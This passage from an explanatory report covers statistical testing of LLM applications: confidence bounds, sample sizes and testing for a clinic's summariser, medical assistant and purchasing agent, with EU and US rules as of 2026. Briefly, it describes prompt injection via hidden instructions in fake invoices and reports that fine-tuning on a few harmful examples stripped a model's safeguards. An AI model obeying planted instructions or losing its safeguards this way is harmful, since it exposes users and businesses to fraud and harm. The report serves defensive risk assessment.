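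This is far too optimistic. "Knowing nothing" here means treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and 130 clean tests rule out nearly all of that range. This leads to the conclusion that the maker's tests must apply. But the calculation gives almost no weight to the possibility that matters most to the firm, that its changes raised the failure rate to something like 0.5%.

#### When the formulas don't apply

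Both formulas assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A firm can easily write 3,000 tests that cover only 100 situations, each worded 30 ways. If the assistant's answer depends only on the situation, the firm has run just 100 independent tests, and the limit is 3%.

People also choose test cases deliberately. If the clinic's nurse picks the hardest cases she can think of, a run with no failures is stronger evidence of safety than the formula implies, but it is weaker evidence if she picks cases much like those the firm used to write the prompt. To estimate the failure rate among real patients, the firm needs cases drawn at random from its logs.

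Mistakes by the judge model weaken the result too. If the judge misses 40% of failures, each test has only a 60% chance of revealing one, and the limit after 3,000 clean tests is:

3 / (0.6 × 3,000) ≈ 0.17%

The firm would need 5,000 tests to get back to 0.1%.

The assumptions do not hold when someone attacks the assistant. Suppose one message in 100,000 would make it reveal an appointment. A random set of 3,000 messages has a 97% chance of missing that message, but an attacker who finds it can send it every day. Tests with no failures can put an upper limit on the rate of accidents, but for attacks the firm can report only how long skilled people tried and what they achieved. It should also limit the damage a successful attack can do.

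### How many cases reveal a decline

A firm that has changed its application often wants to know only whether it got worse. If the failure rate rises from p₁ to p₂, and the firm tests each version on a separate set of n cases, it needs roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. For a rise from 1% to 2%:

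n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

| Rise in failure rate | Cases needed per version |
|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | about 100 |
| 10% to 20% | about 200 |
| 1% to 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | about 23,500 |

Running the same cases on both versions usually reduces these numbers, as in the comparison of the clinic's old and new models.

Large declines in safety take few tests to find. A few dozen requests would have revealed the collapse in Llama-3.2-3B's refusals after training on code. But a doubling of the failure rate gets harder to detect as the model gets safer, because the firm has to run many more tests to see any failures. A firm may reasonably care less about a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, which adds only one failure per 1,000 cases, unless each failure could kill somebody.

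Running the tests needn't cost much. At the rate Cartagena and Teixeira paid for their 17,000 runs, testing two versions on 23,500 cases each would cost about $330. Writing thousands of different cases and having people check the answers costs far more. A nurse who spent two minutes on each of 2,300 conversations would need about 77 hours. So a firm that wants to save money should first work out which cases a person needs to read.

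### Three applications

Suppose the firm builds the clinic three more applications. The first summarises referral letters for staff, using an unmodified model with no tools. The second is a medical assistant, fine-tuned on past consultations, that answers patients' questions but can't take actions. The third is an agent that orders gloves and syringes and pays the invoices.

| Application | May drop | May shorten | Must keep |
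|---|---|---|---|
| Letter summariser | General harmful requests; forbidden actions | Prompt injection | Facts left out or changed |
| Fine-tuned medical assistant | Forbidden actions | General harmful requests | Medical safety; over-refusal; trials with patients |
| Purchasing agent | General chat, such as political even-handedness | Known injection attacks | Payment limits; adaptive attacks; checks of what it actually did |

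**The summariser** benefits most from the maker's testing. It uses the same weights the maker tested, and staff have little reason to ask a summariser for malware, so the firm can accept the maker's refusal results. A planted line in a letter could still distort a summary, but it couldn't make the model send anything. Testing a few dozen such letters should be enough to see how the model reacts.

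The maker's tests won't show whether a summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy. If the nurse compares 300 summaries with the original letters and finds no serious omissions, the upper limit on the rate of serious omissions is 1%. A clinic that receives 500 letters a month could still get up to five bad summaries a month, which is too many if they leave out allergies. The firm could run thousands more tests, or it could have ordinary software copy the allergy section word for word and let the model summarise the rest.

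A safer model saves much less testing for **the medical assistant**, because the firm would have to repeat the fine-tuning on any safer model it moved to. The firm can start by testing 100 general harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, which would probably reveal a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 10%. If there is no large change, the firm can stop testing for dangers such as weapons and spend its time on overdoses, changes of dose and chest pain, for which it might well want the 2,300 cases per version. It can skip tests of forbidden actions only while the assistant has no tools.

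**The purchasing agent** is where an upgrade looks most attractive, since resistance to prompt injection has improved so much. Suppose fraudsters send 1,000 fake invoices a year with hidden instructions, and the most the agent can lose on any one of them is $5,000. The worst-case expected loss is the number of attacks times the success rate times that maximum:

1,000 × 1% × $5,000 = $50,000

With a model that is ten times harder to fool:

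1,000 × 0.1% × $5,000 = $5,000

With the old model and a limit of $200 per invoice:

1,000 × 1% × $200 = $2,000

Here, the limit helps more than the better model and is much easier to test. The limit is ordinary software, which should treat the same payment the same way every time, so a few dozen well-chosen cases can replace thousands of random ones. The firm should test payments of $199, $200 and $201, a payment in another currency, and one invoice split into three. With both the limit and the new model, the expected loss is $200 a year.

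The firm still needs someone to attack the agent and adapt to its replies, because the success rates in this calculation are guesses and attackers will keep changing their methods.

### The law as of December 2026

The firm decides how to divide up the testing in all three cases, but the law sets a minimum for some applications. These are the main rules in the European Union and the United States:

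| Rules | Who has duties | What they cover | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model makers | The model | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Mainly the application's provider | The application | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Mainly the product's provider | The application | From 2 August 2028 |
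| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | The model | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | The model | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers of such models | The model | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| NIST's framework | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Both | Since 2023 |

Everything that is already compulsory in this table concerns the model. The duties to test an application are a year or more away.

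#### What model makers owe in Europe

A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it for the authorities and the builders who use it. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 training operations, the company must also test it (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out these duties and the August 2027 compliance deadline for models released before August 2025.

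The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). The European Commission can now inspect models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

A maker can't avoid the extra duties for systemic-risk models by making its model safer. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) rejects safeguards, whether in place or planned, as grounds for taking a model off the systemic-risk list. In the Commission's view, such a model still poses the risks, and its maker must keep assessing them. Under European policy, then, safeguards don't reduce the testing required of a model's maker, but the guidelines don't settle how much testing others must do.

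Builders may not get the figures they need to decide how much less testing to do. The results of the maker's evaluations go in the documentation that authorities can request. The FAQ's list of information for builders includes the model's intended tasks, instructions for integrating it and the kind of data used to test it, but not the results. Makers of free and open-source models don't have to give builders even that information, unless the model poses systemic risk.

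#### When fine-tuning makes a builder responsible for the model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a builder who significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk takes on a maker's duties for it. As a rough test, a change counts as significant if it takes more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. If the builder can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

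The clinic's firm is nowhere near it. Computing power is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of training text. Suppose the maker trained the model on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and the firm goes three times through old consultations containing 2.5 million tokens:

(3 × 2.5 million) / 15 trillion = 0.00005%

It would need nearly 670,000 times as much training to reach a third.

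A measure of computing power doesn't show whether a model has become less safe, though. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to undo its safeguards, according to the policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024). A builder could undo a current model's safeguards, accidentally or deliberately, and remain far below the threshold.

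The threshold is defensible because the Commission wants to identify when somebody has in effect made a new model, and it would be absurd to require every firm with a few thousand booking messages to write the documentation expected of a model's maker. The Commission also accepts that few modifications meet the threshold today and that it may change its approach. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the law.

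Even above the threshold, the builder has to document only the modification. But a builder who modifies a model with systemic risk must also notify the Commission and take on the extra duties.

Henderson and colleagues wanted model companies to warn customers that safeguards may not survive fine-tuning. They also wanted governments to concentrate on how people use models downstream, which the European rules do only for certain uses.

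#### Testing high-risk applications

Article 9 of the AI Act contains the duties most relevant to this subject. The provider of a high-risk application must test it before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page. The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse, review the risks throughout the application's life and use what it learns from monitoring.

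A threshold of that kind might be "fewer than 0.1% of answers recommend a dangerous dose, with 95% confidence", and the provider would again need 3,000 clean tests to meet it. Article 9 sets no number, and it doesn't settle whether a provider may count the maker's tests towards its own. A builder who plans to count them should record its value of w and the reasons for it.

These duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. As of its October 2026 update, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline lists one finished standard, on quality management, and the rest are still in development.

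Whether an application counts as high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. The loan assistant that Seth and colleagues tested would face the December 2027 deadline if a European lender used it on people. SEEK's job-matching feature might too, since the rules cover employment. The clinic's medical assistant would probably be a medical device if the firm sold it to diagnose patients or recommend treatment. AI in medical devices has until August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The letter summariser is probably outside the rules as long as it only saves staff time.

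The purchasing agent is on neither list, although it is the only one of the three tools that could empty the clinic's bank account. The Act classifies applications by their field of use, so its high-risk rules may not require a builder to test an agent, even one with a great deal of power.

A builder can also become responsible for an application somebody else made. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company counts as the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk application, substantially modifies one, or gives a general-purpose application a high-risk purpose. The original provider must then hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But it avoids these duties if it clearly specifies that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk one. A builder should check for this restriction before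 choosing a supplier.

Companies that supply a model for a high-risk application must agree in writing with the application's builder on what information and technical access they will provide. The builder can use this agreement to ask for test results missing from the standard documentation. The July regulation added fines for breaking either duty.

The same regulation could discourage builders from moving to a safer model. High-risk applications already on sale when the rules take effect are exempt from most of them until their design changes significantly. If a new base model counts as a significant change, upgrading would subject the application to all the rules, and a builder might keep an older, less safe model to avoid them. The text is unclear on this point. In June, the EU's AI Office was still working on guidelines about substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems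 under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

#### American states and NIST

The three American state laws regulate almost entirely what the model's developer does. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes furthest with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

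The clinic's firm will never have $500 million in revenue. The harms it worries about, such as a cancelled scan, also fall far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The laws may give the firm better information about the model, and audits could make that information more trustworthy, but the laws don't require anyone to test what the firm built.

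Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does cover the application. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends measuring a system's performance in conditions similar to those in which it will be used, and monitoring any pretrained model inside it as part of regular maintenance. This advice is voluntary, but a customer can make it binding by putting it in a contract. The clinic could refuse to pay for the purchasing agent until the firm has shown that the $200 limit holds, and could require the firm to show it again after every change to the payment software.
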